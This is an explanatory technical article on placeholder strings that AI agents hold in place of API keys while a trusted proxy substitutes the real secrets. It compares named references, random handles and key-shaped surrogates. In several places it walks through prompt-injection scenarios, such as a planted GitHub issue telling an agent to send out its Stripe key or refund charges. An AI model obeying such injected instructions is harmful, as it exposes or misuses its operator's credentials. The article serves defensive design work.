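# Placeholder tokens that stand in for real secrets in AI agents

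## What a placeholder is and what it must do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service, and reads the result before choosing the next. Most useful services require a secret, which is a value that grants access, such as an API key, a token or a password. A placeholder is a string that the agent holds in place of the secret and that the service would not accept. The agent's requests pass through a proxy, a trusted program outside the agent's reach, which replaces the placeholder with the real secret as each request leaves, a step called substitution. OpenAI documents this method for agents that run on its servers, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced it for agents that run on Anthropic's.

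Suppose a software company runs an agent to look after failed payments. Each morning the agent checks Stripe, the payment processor, for charges that failed overnight. If a bug seems to be the cause, it opens an issue on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. It also posts a summary to the staff's Slack channel. The agent therefore needs a Stripe key, a GitHub token and a Slack bot token. A thief would probably want the Stripe key most. According to Stripe's *Authentication*, a key that begins with `sk_live_` gives access to every resource in the account. The same page recommends restricted keys (`rk_live_`) with only the permissions the job needs.

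### How an agent leaks a secret

Programs commonly receive their secrets through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A client library, ready-made code for talking to one service, then attaches the secret to every request. Stripe advises developers to use their platform's secrets vault, or environment variables if the platform has none.

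This arrangement is less safe with an agent, because the agent can run nearly any command, including the one that prints all its environment variables. The output then enters the agent's context, which is all the text the model reads: its instructions, the user's messages, the files it has opened and the results of its commands. *SlotGuard* (2026), a paper on private data in agent transcripts, describes a credential that turns up in a tool's ordinary output. Once a credential is in the transcript, it goes to the company that runs the model and stays in the transcript through later turns.

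Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe five stages in which a secret leaks and is misused. First, the secret enters a prompt, a source file or a tool's configuration. Second, it is copied into conversation history, logs, memory stores and generated code. Third, something elicits it, such as a model error or a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. Fourth, the secret authorises whatever its permissions allow. Fifth, a thief can keep using a long-lived token outside the agent. If the agent never holds the secret, the first two stages do not occur.

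Anthropic encountered the third stage in its own product. An early design of its Managed Agents service ran the model's code in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection therefore "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". Narrower permissions would have limited the loss, but the engineers did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token, so they moved the tokens out of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs.

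### One request, step by step

OpenAI's example is a GitHub call, which fits the payments agent well. Before the agent starts, the company stores the real token in a vault under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN` and lists `api.github.com` as an allowed host, a destination for which the proxy may replace the placeholder with the real token. The sandbox starts with the placeholder in the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

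1. A program in the sandbox, either a client library or the command-line tool `curl`, reads the variable and writes the placeholder into the request's Authorization header, the line in which a caller identifies itself: `Authorization: Bearer <placeholder>`.

2. The request goes to the proxy. In fnox's *Credential proxy*, which describes a tool for a developer's own machine, a second environment variable, `HTTPS_PROXY`, directs programs there.

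3. The proxy decrypts the connection. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a program and a server, and an ordinary proxy would see only scrambled bytes. This one ends the encrypted connection itself, with a certificate from a private certificate authority that the programs in the sandbox have instructions to trust. Without this step the method fails: on connections that the proxy does not decrypt, NVIDIA's *Providers* warns, placeholders travel on to the service unresolved. (The page documents OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents.)

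4. The proxy finds the placeholder. In a Bearer header it stands in plain view. Stripe's usual method, HTTP Basic authentication, hides it a little, because the client joins the key to a colon and encodes the result in base64, an alphabet for carrying arbitrary data as text. A search for the literal string would miss it, so NVIDIA's proxy decodes such headers, makes the replacement and encodes them again.

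5. The proxy checks the destination against the secret's allowed hosts. fnox also compares the method, path and header with a rule, so that a token can serve for reading and opening issues in one repository and for nothing else. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the guide to a similar local tool, adds a check that the server holds a valid public certificate for its name.

6. The proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection. GitHub sees an ordinary authenticated call and answers it.

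If the agent prints `GITHUB_TOKEN` afterwards, it still sees the placeholder. OpenAI keeps separate lists of the hosts an agent may connect to and the hosts that may receive a secret. For example, the agent might be allowed to read a public documentation site, but the proxy would never attach the GitHub token to a request to that site.

When NVIDIA's proxy recognises a placeholder but cannot resolve it, it rejects the request with an HTTP 500 error. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where a proxy forwards the request anyway.

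### Why the proxy does not simply add the header

Much of the work of designing placeholders seems avoidable. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a proxy that matches a request's destination to a rule, decrypts the connection and adds the Authorization header itself. The agent's code sends the request without a credential, so it doesn't need a placeholder.

Many client libraries will not run without a credential value. OpenAI's Python library checks its arguments for a key, then the variable `OPENAI_API_KEY`, and raises an error if it finds neither. Aembit's *Client library patterns for Agent Proxy*, written for users of a commercial credential proxy, gives `ValueError: client_secret is required` as a typical error. The program stops before it sends a request into which a proxy could insert the real secret.

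A constant would fix that, and some proxies need nothing more. Docker's *Manage credentials* suggests setting a required variable to a word such as `proxy-managed`. Docker's proxy ignores the word, picks the credential by destination and overwrites the authentication header. Such a string is a dummy value, which only fills a required setting. Aembit's term "placeholder credential" covers dummy values too, and Aembit says that any non-empty text will do if the library accepts it. Docker also offers true placeholders, which it calls custom secrets. For these, the proxy generates a distinctive string, searches the request headers for it and replaces it with the real secret. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, lets users choose for each service whether the proxy should set a header or swap a placeholder.

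Unlike a dummy value, a placeholder can identify which secret the program needs. Say the company issues two GitHub tokens, one that can only read code and one that can open issues. Both belong to `api.github.com`, so the destination alone doesn't determine which to use. The same ambiguity arises with OpenAI's other kind of credential, which OpenAI selects by server address. If several match, the developer must name one.

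The placeholder also marks where in the request the secret belongs. The secret often goes in an Authorization header, but some of Google's interfaces take the key as a parameter in the web address, and the messaging service Telegram requires the bot's token in the middle of the path. Without a placeholder, a proxy has to know the location in advance. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault that adds headers, and one of their two connections, to an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, failed with an HTTP 400 error. The vault had put the key in an Authorization header, but the service required it in the address. No secret leaked. With a placeholder, the client's own code, which already follows the service's rules, puts the string in the right place.

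This helps only if the proxy searches the part of the request that contains the placeholder. fnox substitutes only in headers. NVIDIA covers headers, URL parameters and path segments, but not request bodies. Anthropic's *Credentials* lists separate switches for headers and bodies.

### Reading a secret and using it

A placeholder prevents an agent from reading a secret but still lets the agent use it. Suppose an attacker opens an issue in the company's GitHub repository with a hidden instruction to send the Stripe key to the attacker's server. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets only the placeholder, which Stripe will reject. Deno, which offers a sandbox for untrusted code, calls this sequence of injection and theft the most common attack path against AI systems. But the placeholder doesn't stop the attack if the hidden instruction is to refund every charge from last month. The agent sends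 the request to `api.stripe.com`, the proxy attaches the real key, and the refunds go through.

Kenney and colleagues estimated the difference by rating eight threats before and after a vault takes custody of the secrets, on a scale that runs to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the judgements of researchers at Corvic AI, who were testing their own vault, so the order of the threats is more trustworthy than the scores. Their experiments support the first half of the claim. All 16 probes gave the expected result. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated GitHub call but found no credential in its environment variables, in the usual credential files or in the replies of three services that echo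 back whatever they receive. The sample is small, but it shows that code in a running system can use a credential without being able to read it.

The company needs other tools to limit how the agent uses the key. A restricted Stripe key without permission to issue refunds would stop the attack above, and so would a proxy rule that only lets the agent read charges.

The protection against reading also has gaps. An allowed host may repeat a secret in its reply, as some error pages do. Varlock removes secrets from replies, but only from uncompressed text of up to 2 MB, and the agent can ask the server for a compressed reply. If the proxy runs under the same user account as the agent, the agent may also be able to read the secret from its original store. Varlock and fnox tell users to add a container or a virtual machine if they need real isolation.

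Placeholders also prevent some legitimate work, because certain services require a signature that the client computes from the secret, and one computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such secrets in their own application, which carries out the operation when the agent requests it. Placeholders do, however, let the company replace a compromised key without changing the agent's code. Anthropic's running sessions use the new key on their next call, while OpenAI requires a new session.

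### Four demands on the string

The first requirement is that client software must accept the placeholder. Sometimes any text will do, but some libraries check the format of the key. Stripe's library does this, so Varlock recommends a placeholder beginning with `sk_test_` for the Stripe key. Some of Slack's libraries make a similar check. The proxy must also be able to recognise the placeholder after it has passed through headers, web addresses and encodings.

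A placeholder must not collide with other text, because the proxy finds placeholders by searching text. If the company used the word `token` as the placeholder for its GitHub token, the proxy could insert the secret into any header containing that word. The three placeholders must also differ from one another, or the proxy might send the Slack token where the GitHub token should go.

An attacker should gain little by guessing or copying a placeholder. Copies will spread, since the model's provider receives the context and logs preserve it. The usefulness of a copy depends largely on who can send requests through the proxy. A copy is useless to someone without that access, but a second agent behind the same proxy might be able to use it to make requests with the first agent's Stripe key. The use of a copied placeholder by anyone other than its intended holder is called a replay.

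Finally, a placeholder should do no harm where no proxy replaces it. The agent may write it into a file or commit it to the repository, and in Varlock's default mode, a request to a host without a rule goes through unchanged, so the host receives the placeholder. In these cases the string should reveal nothing useful and preferably not set off scanners that search code for leaked keys.

It is hard to satisfy all four at once. A string that resembles a Stripe key closely enough for Stripe's library may resemble it closely enough for a scanner too. Existing designs fall into three families:

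- References and handles point to a secret that the proxy keeps. A named reference states in readable form which secret it stands for, like the `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}` of the open-source proxy sproxy, and a random handle is a string of random characters that the proxy looks up in a table.
- A key-shaped surrogate, also called a format-preserving surrogate, is a false key with the prefix, length and alphabet of a real one.
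- A sealed secret is the real secret in encrypted form, locked with the proxy's public key so that only the proxy can open it, and usually packed together with rules for its use; Starpod, a system for running agents, similarly encrypts the value and its allowed hosts into one token.

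## References by name and random handles

The simplest placeholders contain no part of the secret, not even in encrypted form. The proxy looks up the placeholder in a table and replaces it with the matching secret. This lookup works the same way for named references and random handles, but the two differ in what a reader can learn from the string and how long the string keeps working.

### Named references

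For the payments agent's GitHub token, OpenShell would use the placeholder `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN`. The last part is the name of an environment variable, and the fixed words before it mark the string as a placeholder. NVIDIA's *Set Up MCP Servers* describes how NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for setting up agents inside OpenShell, creates such a placeholder. A developer connects a GitHub tool with a NemoClaw command that includes the option `--env GITHUB_MCP_TOKEN`. NemoClaw reads the token from that variable on the developer's machine, stores it with OpenShell, and then writes `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_MCP_TOKEN` into a configuration file in the sandbox. NemoClaw keeps only the variable's name in its own records.

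Even a readable name has to be looked up in a table. OpenShell's `SecretResolver` holds a map from placeholder strings to real values, which only the trusted supervisor process can read. Each name must be unique within a sandbox. OpenShell rejects an update that would put two GitHub tokens under `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and NVIDIA's *Providers v2* recommends a separate variable name for each token.

microsandbox's *Secrets*, the manual for a tool that runs agents' code in virtual machines, gives `$MSB_` plus the variable's name as the default and lets developers supply a string of their own. Inside the machine the setting reads `GITHUB_TOKEN=$MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN`, as the Applied Go Weekly Newsletter (2026) showed in August. The dollar sign is part of the string, although a shell may take it for the start of a variable. sproxy puts the name in double braces, `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}`. It also sets an environment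 variable for client libraries, but fills that one with a random handle.

### Random handles

The source code of zerobox, a program that runs any command in a sandbox, shows how it creates and uses random handles. At startup, zerobox takes 32 random bytes, writes them as 64 hexadecimal characters and adds the prefix `ZEROBOX_SECRET_`. It doesn't compute the string from the secret, because an attacker could then test guesses at the secret offline. For each secret, it keeps the variable's name, the placeholder, the real value and the allowed hosts in memory. When a request leaves, zerobox searches the headers for the placeholders of secrets whose allowed hosts match the destination.

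An empty host list matches every destination, so a developer who forgets to fill it in loses most of the protection. If an injected instruction made the agent send the GitHub token to an attacker's server, the attacker would receive the real token.

Deno and the code libraries eryx and agentkernel generate similar strings, as does Docker for its custom secrets. Gondolin's *Secrets Handling* describes another virtual-machine sandbox that does the same.

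| System | Placeholder | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| zerobox | `ZEROBOX_SECRET_` + 64 hexadecimal characters | The table exists only in memory |
| Deno | `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_` + a long hexadecimal string | Works only for approved hosts |
| Docker | `sbx-cs-` + a random part | Developers may choose their own string; the format may change |
| Gondolin | `GONDOLIN_SECRET_` + a random part | The proxy blocks a request that takes it to any other host |
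| sproxy | `sproxy_v1_` + a random part | New in each session, and dead when the session ends |
| eryx | `ERYX_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_` + random hexadecimal characters | New on each use |
| agentkernel | `AGENTKERNEL_PLACEHOLDER_` + a random part | Works in headers and request bodies |

The prefix identifies the product but not the service. According to a comment in agentkernel's code, the prefix makes placeholders easy to search for. In eryx, the function that generates a handle takes the secret's name as an argument but doesn't use it.

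### microsandbox's case for readable names

An earlier microsandbox page advertised random handles such as `msb_placeholder_a7f3...`. Its developers later switched to names, and microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* gives three reasons for the choice.

One advantage of references by name is that they make logs easier to read. Suppose the payments agent's call to Slack fails, and the client library prints the request's headers in its error message. If the header contains `$MSB_STRIPE_API_KEY`, an engineer can see at once that the program picked up the wrong credential. A random handle would show only that the program sent some credential, and the engineer would have to look it up. Names help most where the string appears without its variable's name beside it.

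The need for stable tests is a weaker reason to avoid random handles. Developers often check a program by comparing its output with a saved copy from an earlier run, and a placeholder that changes on every run makes the comparison fail even if nothing is wrong. But all of a product's handles share a prefix, so the test can find each handle and replace it with a constant before comparing.

The post also argues that names make it easier to review an incident, because nobody has to decode a substitution table. This matters more because the table may no longer exist by then. zerobox keeps it in memory, and a handle from sproxy stops working when its session ends. However, a proxy can save the link between handle and name. sproxy's audit log names the secret in a blocked request, for example `secret:GITHUB_TOKEN`. zerobox's debugging output lists each variable's name with its placeholder and hides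 only the real value, so a saved copy would let reviewers decode any handle from that run.

Readable names help in logs only if the logs include them. When an agent sends a placeholder to a destination outside the credential's permitted endpoints, OpenShell refuses the request and records a security finding. According to NVIDIA, that finding omits the secret, the placeholder and the variable's name.

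### What the names reveal

microsandbox concedes that a predictable placeholder will "advertise what credentials this runtime carries". An attacker can use such an inventory to decide what to try. A hidden instruction to refund last month's charges is worth planting only if the agent has a Stripe key. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* also treats this kind of information as worth protecting. It tells developers to keep NemoClaw's files out of repositories and bug reports, partly because the configuration can reveal which providers they have registered.

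Random handles keep an agent's inventory of secrets private only when they appear without identifying context, as in a header copied out of its request. An agent that prints its whole environment reveals the inventory with either named references or random handles, because the variable is still named `STRIPE_API_KEY`. If a log records a request's destination, `api.stripe.com` is as informative as the name would be.

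microsandbox's answer to the problem is to block requests to unknown hosts. This works against an instruction to post the agent's placeholders to an attacker's server, because the request never gets there.

It doesn't work for data that leaves by a permitted route. In an example from the same post, the agent's monitoring library sends a trace of each session, including tool calls, headers and placeholders, to the company's trace store. In microsandbox, this upload is meant to succeed with the placeholders unchanged, so the inventory leaves the sandbox by design. The harm is probably small if only the company's engineers can read the store. The model's provider also receives any names that enter the agent's context.

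The payments agent has a riskier route because it is allowed to open GitHub issues, which requires `api.github.com` to be on its list of permitted hosts. If it pastes a failed request into an issue in a public repository, anyone can read `$MSB_STRIPE_API_KEY` there. An attacker could have asked the agent to post that name in a comment on an earlier issue. The real key stays safe, since microsandbox doesn't substitute secrets in request bodies by default and would replace the Stripe placeholder only for Stripe's hosts anyway. Gondolin warns developers that code in the sandbox can upload anything it can read to an allowed host.

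Blocking therefore keeps the inventory from unknown servers, but anyone who can read the permitted ones may still see it. This exposure is tolerable for many agents, because an attacker could guess that an agent which handles failed payments has a Stripe key. It is more serious if a variable's name includes a customer or an unannounced project. The company could then give both the variable and the placeholder a neutral label, such as `CRED_7`, that only its staff would understand. microsandbox's option for custom placeholders allows this.

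### Joining a name to a random part

A placeholder could also combine a random marker with the secret's name. The Slack token's placeholder might be `7f3a9c_SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`, though with a longer marker. The name lets engineers see in a log which credential a program used, and the marker makes the placeholder hard to guess from the variable's name alone. If each sandbox has a different marker, reviewers can also tell which sandbox a leaked placeholder came from, which they couldn't do with `$MSB_SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`.

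The mixed form keeps logs readable and is hard to guess, but it still reveals the inventory because the name is in the string. Tests must also once again strip out the part that changes.

sproxy comes closer to that second combination, because the agent's environment contains a random handle while the proxy's own log gives the name. An engineer with access to the log can identify the secret, and a stranger who finds the handle in a GitHub issue cannot. The company has to preserve the log, and it covers only requests that reached the proxy. A handle in an error message from a program that crashed before sending anything would stay unexplained.

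### Dummy values and the choice between two secrets

A dummy value has neither a name nor a random part. Under Docker's standard method, the variable for every secret can contain the same word, `proxy-managed`, because the proxy looks up secrets by service instead of by placeholder. A reader can't learn from the word which secrets exist, and the word never goes out of date.

Because Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header, it also stops an attack that placeholder substitution would miss. A hidden instruction might contain the attacker's own GitHub token and tell the agent to upload the company's code with it. A proxy that searches for placeholders would find none and leave the attacker's token in the header. Docker's proxy replaces that token with the company's, so the upload doesn't run under the attacker's account.

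The disadvantage appears when two secrets serve one host, such as the company's read-only GitHub token and its token that can open issues. Docker's built-in GitHub service covers both `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but the proxy chooses the secret by service and domain, so a program can't select a token through its choice of variable. If the company stores the more powerful token, even requests to read a file are sent with write access, but if it stores the read-only token, the agent can't open issues.

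A program can't choose to send a request without the token, either. The GitHub service also covers `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which serves individual files, and the proxy adds the token there even if the file is public. With a placeholder system, the program could leave the placeholder out of the request.

Docker gives the company two ways around the problem. The company can store a different token for each of two sandboxes and divide the work between them. Or it can register custom secrets, each with its own variable and placeholder, so that the placeholder again determines which token to use. Docker recommends the standard method wherever it fits and still labels custom secrets experimental.

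### Rotation

Rotating a secret means replacing it with a new one, either on a schedule or because someone may have stolen it. The proxy stores the new value in the old row, and the agent keeps using the same placeholder.

The new value may not take effect immediately. In Docker's system, a service secret that belongs to one sandbox changes immediately, but a global one changes only when the developer recreates the sandbox. Docker can also fetch a secret from a password manager such as 1Password. It caches the value for 55 minutes by default, so it could keep sending a revoked Stripe key until the cache expires. Developers can shorten this period or have Docker fetch the secret for every use.

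NVIDIA's *Credential Rotation* explains that replacing the model provider's key in NemoClaw normally requires only rerunning the setup command. But replacing a Slack token requires rebuilding the sandbox, because NemoClaw resolves messaging credentials when the sandbox starts.

The placeholder stays the same when the secret is rotated, so looking at it doesn't show whether the rotation worked. NemoClaw's `credentials list` command confirms that a credential exists but doesn't check its value. Its `status` command counts a service as reachable even if the service replies with HTTP 401, the code for a failed login. NVIDIA therefore tells developers to finish a rotation with a real request, such as a test message to Slack.

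OpenShell can also put a revision number in the reference. For the search service Tavily, the placeholder is `openshell:resolve:env:v<revision>_TAVILY_API_KEY`. A program already running when the key changes keeps its old environment, including the old reference, until someone restarts it. According to NVIDIA, the proxy refuses requests that use the old reference once the credential behind it expires.

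Saving a copy of a reference is risky because its revision number can become outdated. NVIDIA explains that NemoClaw leaves the Tavily reference out of `.env` files, which hold settings that a program loads at startup. Otherwise, the agent could load an old reference from the file and overwrite the current one. OpenShell's code does have separate resolvers for a particular revision and for the current one, as laitingsheng notes in *feat(provider): selective credential passthrough*, a proposed change to the software.

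### Snapshots and lost tables

Deno suggests installing tools once, saving a copy of the sandbox's disk (a snapshot) and starting every later sandbox from it. If an installation script has written the GitHub placeholder into a configuration file, all those sandboxes inherit the file.

The name `$MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN` will work in each new sandbox that has a secret under that variable, but an old handle from sproxy or zerobox will fail because both programs generate new ones. zerobox searches only for the placeholders in its current table, so it leaves the old handle in the header. If the request reaches GitHub, GitHub rejects the handle as a bad token, and an engineer may waste time checking the real token, which is valid. OpenShell's proxy refuses unknown placeholders, which helps the engineer find the actual fault.

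A name that keeps working can also cause trouble, because it stands for whatever secret is now in its row. Suppose the company prepares its snapshot in a test environment, where `STRIPE_API_KEY` is a test key, and then starts the live agent from that snapshot. A leftover script that used `$MSB_STRIPE_API_KEY` to create practice charges would now charge real cards, whereas a random handle from the test environment would have failed. Saved files are safer if they record only the variable's name and each program reads the current placeholder when it starts. This works with both names and handles.

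The proxy can lose the table as well. With named references, the company stores its tokens again under the same names, and the old strings still work. With random handles that existed only in memory, the company has to restart the agent's programs so that they receive new handles. Docker's `sbx reset` command deletes all stored secrets along with the sandboxes' state, so the company must enter its secrets again afterwards.

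NVIDIA describes a more cautious procedure for OpenShell's standard remote providers. If the credential entry a sandbox depends on is missing, NemoClaw stops a rebuild before backing up or deleting anything, even if the developer has supplied the key again. After someone replaces the gateway (the OpenShell component that stores the credentials), the installer can recreate a missing entry, but only if the provider and variable names match a built-in list and the variable has a value on the developer's machine.

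## Placeholders shaped like real keys

The payments agent posts its morning summary to Slack, the first service on which OpenShell's named references failed. Slack bot tokens all start with `xoxb-`, and Slack's client libraries check for that prefix, or for `xapp-` on app tokens, before they open a network connection. When a library found `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` in the variable, it rejected the string, so no request reached the proxy. OpenShell's bug tracker lists the problem as issue 894.

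*[All platforms] Slack channel silently skipped*, a bug report from NVIDIA's test team, describes a failure that was easy to miss. OpenShell held a valid Slack token and the configuration file contained the placeholder, but OpenClaw, the agent program in the sandbox, left Slack out at startup and logged nothing about it. Telegram worked in the same setup. Its client put the placeholder into the web address, where the proxy replaced it.

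### How OpenShell responded

The test team suggested an option to give selected programs the real token. This method, later called passthrough, satisfies the library's check but lets the agent read the token.

In April, *feat(provider): per-credential custom placeholders and passthrough opt-in* (laitingsheng, 2026) proposed two remedies, passthrough and letting a developer choose the placeholder for each secret. Slack's placeholder, for example, could be `xoxb-` followed by any text. The proxy would search for that exact string in headers and URL parameters. It wouldn't replace the string in a URL's path, because OpenShell finds placeholders there by the fixed pattern of its own references. A custom placeholder for Telegram's bot token, which goes in the path, would therefore have failed.

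A later proposal from laitingsheng kept passthrough and postponed custom placeholders, because passthrough by itself handles format checks, secrets that a program uses in its own calculations, and connections that the proxy can't rewrite. But passing a format check doesn't require giving the agent the real secret. Slack's library needed only five familiar characters, and passthrough would have given the agent the whole token.

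In May, *fix(sandbox): rewrite messaging credential placeholders* (ericksoa, 2026) proposed a different form, which the project calls an alias. The example is `provider-OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-API_TOKEN`. By the same pattern, Slack's placeholder would be `xoxb-OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`. The proxy recognises the capitalised marker, reads the variable name after it and replaces the whole string with the secret, so it needs no special rule for Slack. The same change extended substitution to request bodies and to text messages on WebSocket connections, which stay open so either side can send messages at any time.

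OpenShell adopted the aliases. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists them beside the original form and specifies that the proxy resolves an alias only if the variable it names is among the configured credentials. NVIDIA's guide to providers includes no option for passthrough or custom placeholders. However, Slack support was still unsettled when the WebSocket change arrived. The release notes for NemoClaw v0.0.40 described Slack and the other messaging services as needing more real-world testing.

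An alias is still a named reference, so it reveals the variable's name. It also passes only a prefix check. With GitHub's prefix, the same pattern would give `ghp_OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-GITHUB_TOKEN`, which has 38 characters and several hyphens. A classic GitHub token has 40 characters and no hyphens, so a library that checked the length or the allowed characters would reject the alias and need a key-shaped surrogate instead.

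### What client software checks

How closely a surrogate must resemble a key depends on the client. The checks below run from the loosest to the strictest.

| What the client checks | Example | What the surrogate needs |
|---|---|---|
| A value is present | A library that only requires a non-empty setting | Any text |
| Prefix | `xoxb-` on a Slack bot token | The same opening characters |
| Length and alphabet | Exactly 40 letters, digits and underscores | The same length and only permitted characters |
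| Checksum | A GitHub-style token | Final characters computed from the earlier ones |
| Structure and expiry date | A JSON Web Token | Fields that decode correctly and a date in the future |
| Usable cryptographic key | A private key in a file | A newly generated key of the same type |

A key's distinctive format doesn't reliably show whether a client will check it. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* tells developers to set both the identifier and the secret of an AWS key to the word `placeholder`, and then to use any AWS library normally. Real AWS access keys do have a distinctive format, and laitingsheng's first proposal listed their prefixes among the formats that libraries test. According to Varlock's *Proxy routing rules*, general tools such as `curl` accept any placeholder, and format checks typically occur in a service's own library. A developer can find out whether a client checks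 the format by starting it with an obviously false value.

A placeholder for a JSON Web Token (JWT) needs valid contents as well as a plausible appearance. A JWT has three parts separated by dots: a header that names the signing method, a payload of data fields, and a signature. The header and payload are JSON, a common text format for data, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. A client may decode the payload and read `exp`, the token's expiry time. Random letters would fail to decode, and a copied payload with an old expiry time would make the client treat the token as expired.

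The surrogate therefore needs a real header, a payload that contains every field the client reads, and a signature of the right length. The payload shouldn't be a copy of the real one, which may include an email address or account number. But the surrogate must keep the true value of any field the client uses, such as a workspace identifier that it needs to build a web address.

The expiry date creates a further problem, because a client that sees an expired token usually asks the service for a new one, and the reply could bring a real token into the sandbox. OpenShell avoids this for several kinds of login by renewing the token outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA, it stores the material for renewal separately and never injects it. A surrogate can then carry a distant expiry date, since the client doesn't need to renew it.

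Some clients also verify the JWT's signature with the issuer's public key. No surrogate can pass that check, because only the issuer has the private key that makes valid signatures. The developer must verify the real token outside the sandbox or change which key the client trusts.

A placeholder for a private key must have the right mathematical structure as well as the right text around it. If a program loads an RSA key, random characters between the usual header and footer lines will cause an error. A newly generated RSA key will load, and the program can sign with it, but the service will reject the signature because it wasn't made with the company's real key.

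### Building a GitHub-style token

GitHub's engineers explained the design of their current token prefixes in 2021. A classic personal access token consists of `ghp_`, 30 random letters and digits, and a six-character checksum. Other kinds of token have other prefixes, such as `github_pat_` for the newer tokens with narrower permissions, so a surrogate has to match the kind the company uses.

A checksum is a short value computed from the rest of a string, which lets software detect a mistyped or invented one. GitHub uses CRC-32, a standard calculation that turns any text into a whole number below $2^{32}$. It then writes the number in base 62, with the ten digits and the 52 upper- and lower-case letters as numerals. CRC-32 involves no secret, so a surrogate generator can perform the same steps:

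1. Draw 30 letters and digits at random.
2. Compute the CRC-32 of those characters.
3. Write the result in base 62 and add leading zeros until it has six characters.
4. Join `ghp_`, the random characters and the checksum.

A shorter string makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The CRC-32 of `123456789` is 3,421,780,262. In base 62 the numerals have the values 3, 45, 35, 27, 22 and 14, because

$$3\cdot62^5+45\cdot62^4+35\cdot62^3+27\cdot62^2+22\cdot62+14 = 3{,}421{,}780{,}262.$$

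The checksum is `3jZRME` if the digits come first, then the capitals and then the small letters. GitHub's explanation doesn't specify that order or exactly which characters enter the calculation, so a developer should first test whether the procedure reproduces the last six characters of a retired token.

Six random characters would match the checksum only once in $62^6$ (about 57 billion) attempts, so placeholders that copy only a real key's prefix, length and alphabet will almost always fail a checksum test.

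A wrong checksum may be useful in a placeholder. GitHub added the checksum mainly to help secret scanners dismiss false matches without contacting its servers, and a client that only attaches a token has little reason to test it. If the client checks only the prefix and length, it will still run with the wrong checksum, and a scanner can use the mismatch to dismiss the placeholder. GitHub will reject the placeholder whether or not the checksum is correct, because GitHub never issued it.

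### Where surrogates come from

Varlock chooses a placeholder in a fixed order. An explicit value from the developer always wins. The configuration for the agent's Stripe key might include this line:

`@placeholder=sk_test_00000000000000000000000000`

If no placeholder is set explicitly, Varlock generates one from the secret's declared type. For example, the type `string(startsWith=sk-, isLength=20)` produces a 20-character string that starts with `sk-`. Varlock has similar rules for email addresses, identifiers and web addresses. Placeholder web addresses can pass an address check but never lead to a real server, because their host names use the reserved ending `invalid`.

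If the type doesn't determine a format, Varlock builds the placeholder from `vlk_placeholder_`, the variable's name and a part that makes the string unique. It warns the developer when it does this for a secret that the proxy will substitute, because a strict library may reject the placeholder. The warning is harmless for `curl`.

Docker instead lets the developer write a template. The command `sbx secret set-custom` accepts `--placeholder sk-{rand}`, replaces `{rand}` with a random suffix and prints the finished string, which passes a prefix check. The command has no setting for the suffix's length or for a checksum, so a developer whose client checks either one would have to supply the whole string. In Docker's cloud version, the proxy sets a header and doesn't look for the placeholder.

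A random suffix should reveal nothing about the real key. *SlotGuard*, which replaces secrets in transcripts before they reach the model's provider, gives a precise rule for this. Let $v$ be the secret, and let $m(v)$ be the features that the surrogate deliberately keeps, such as the prefix, length and alphabet. The set $\mathcal{F}_{m(v)}$ contains every string with those features. SlotGuard draws the surrogate $z_v$ from that set:

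$$z_v \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal{F}_{m(v)})$$

A uniform draw gives every string in the set the same chance of being chosen. For the classic GitHub token, keeping the prefix, length and letters-and-digits alphabet leaves 36 free characters, so there are $62^{36}$ possible surrogates. If the checksum must also be valid, only the first 30 characters are free, and the number falls to $62^{30}$, or about $2^{178}$. The four steps above draw uniformly from this smaller set, because every choice of 30 characters has exactly one checksum.

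Given $m(v)$, the surrogate is independent of the secret. Someone who copies the false GitHub token learns that the company has a classic GitHub token of 40 characters, but nothing about its 30 random characters. The guarantee assumes an ideal random source and covers only the surrogate itself. *SlotGuard* points out that repeated appearances and the surrounding text can still reveal information.

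If an engineer keeps the last four characters of the real Stripe key in the surrogate, so that staff can match it to an entry in Stripe's dashboard, those characters become part of $m(v)$, and every log that contains the surrogate reveals them. Four characters of a long key give an attacker little help. A password's length may help more, and a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible surrogates, one of which is the PIN itself. For short secrets, a long random handle is better if the client will accept one.

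SlotGuard draws a surrogate for each secret, stores the pair in a table, and reuses the surrogate whenever the secret appears again. In its tests, between 83.3% and 100% of replacements parsed correctly in the surrounding text, depending on the type of value. Most failures involved awkward personal data or text spread over several lines.

### Format-preserving encryption

Format-preserving encryption sounds like the same technique, but it computes the output from the secret. FF1, a method that the US standards institute NIST published in 2016, can turn a string of 30 letters and digits into another string of 30 letters and digits. Write $E_k$ for encryption with the key $k$ and $D_k$ for decryption. Then

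$$z = E_k(v), \qquad v = D_k(z).$$

To make a GitHub surrogate, the company would encrypt the 30 random characters, keep the `ghp_` prefix and compute a new checksum. The proxy could recover the real token from the surrogate and $k$, so it wouldn't need a table entry for each secret.

The drawback is that anyone who steals $k$ can decrypt every surrogate in old logs and public GitHub issues. A uniformly drawn surrogate doesn't encode the secret, so a thief would also need the proxy's table to recover it. Once that table is deleted, the surrogate can't be traced back to the secret.

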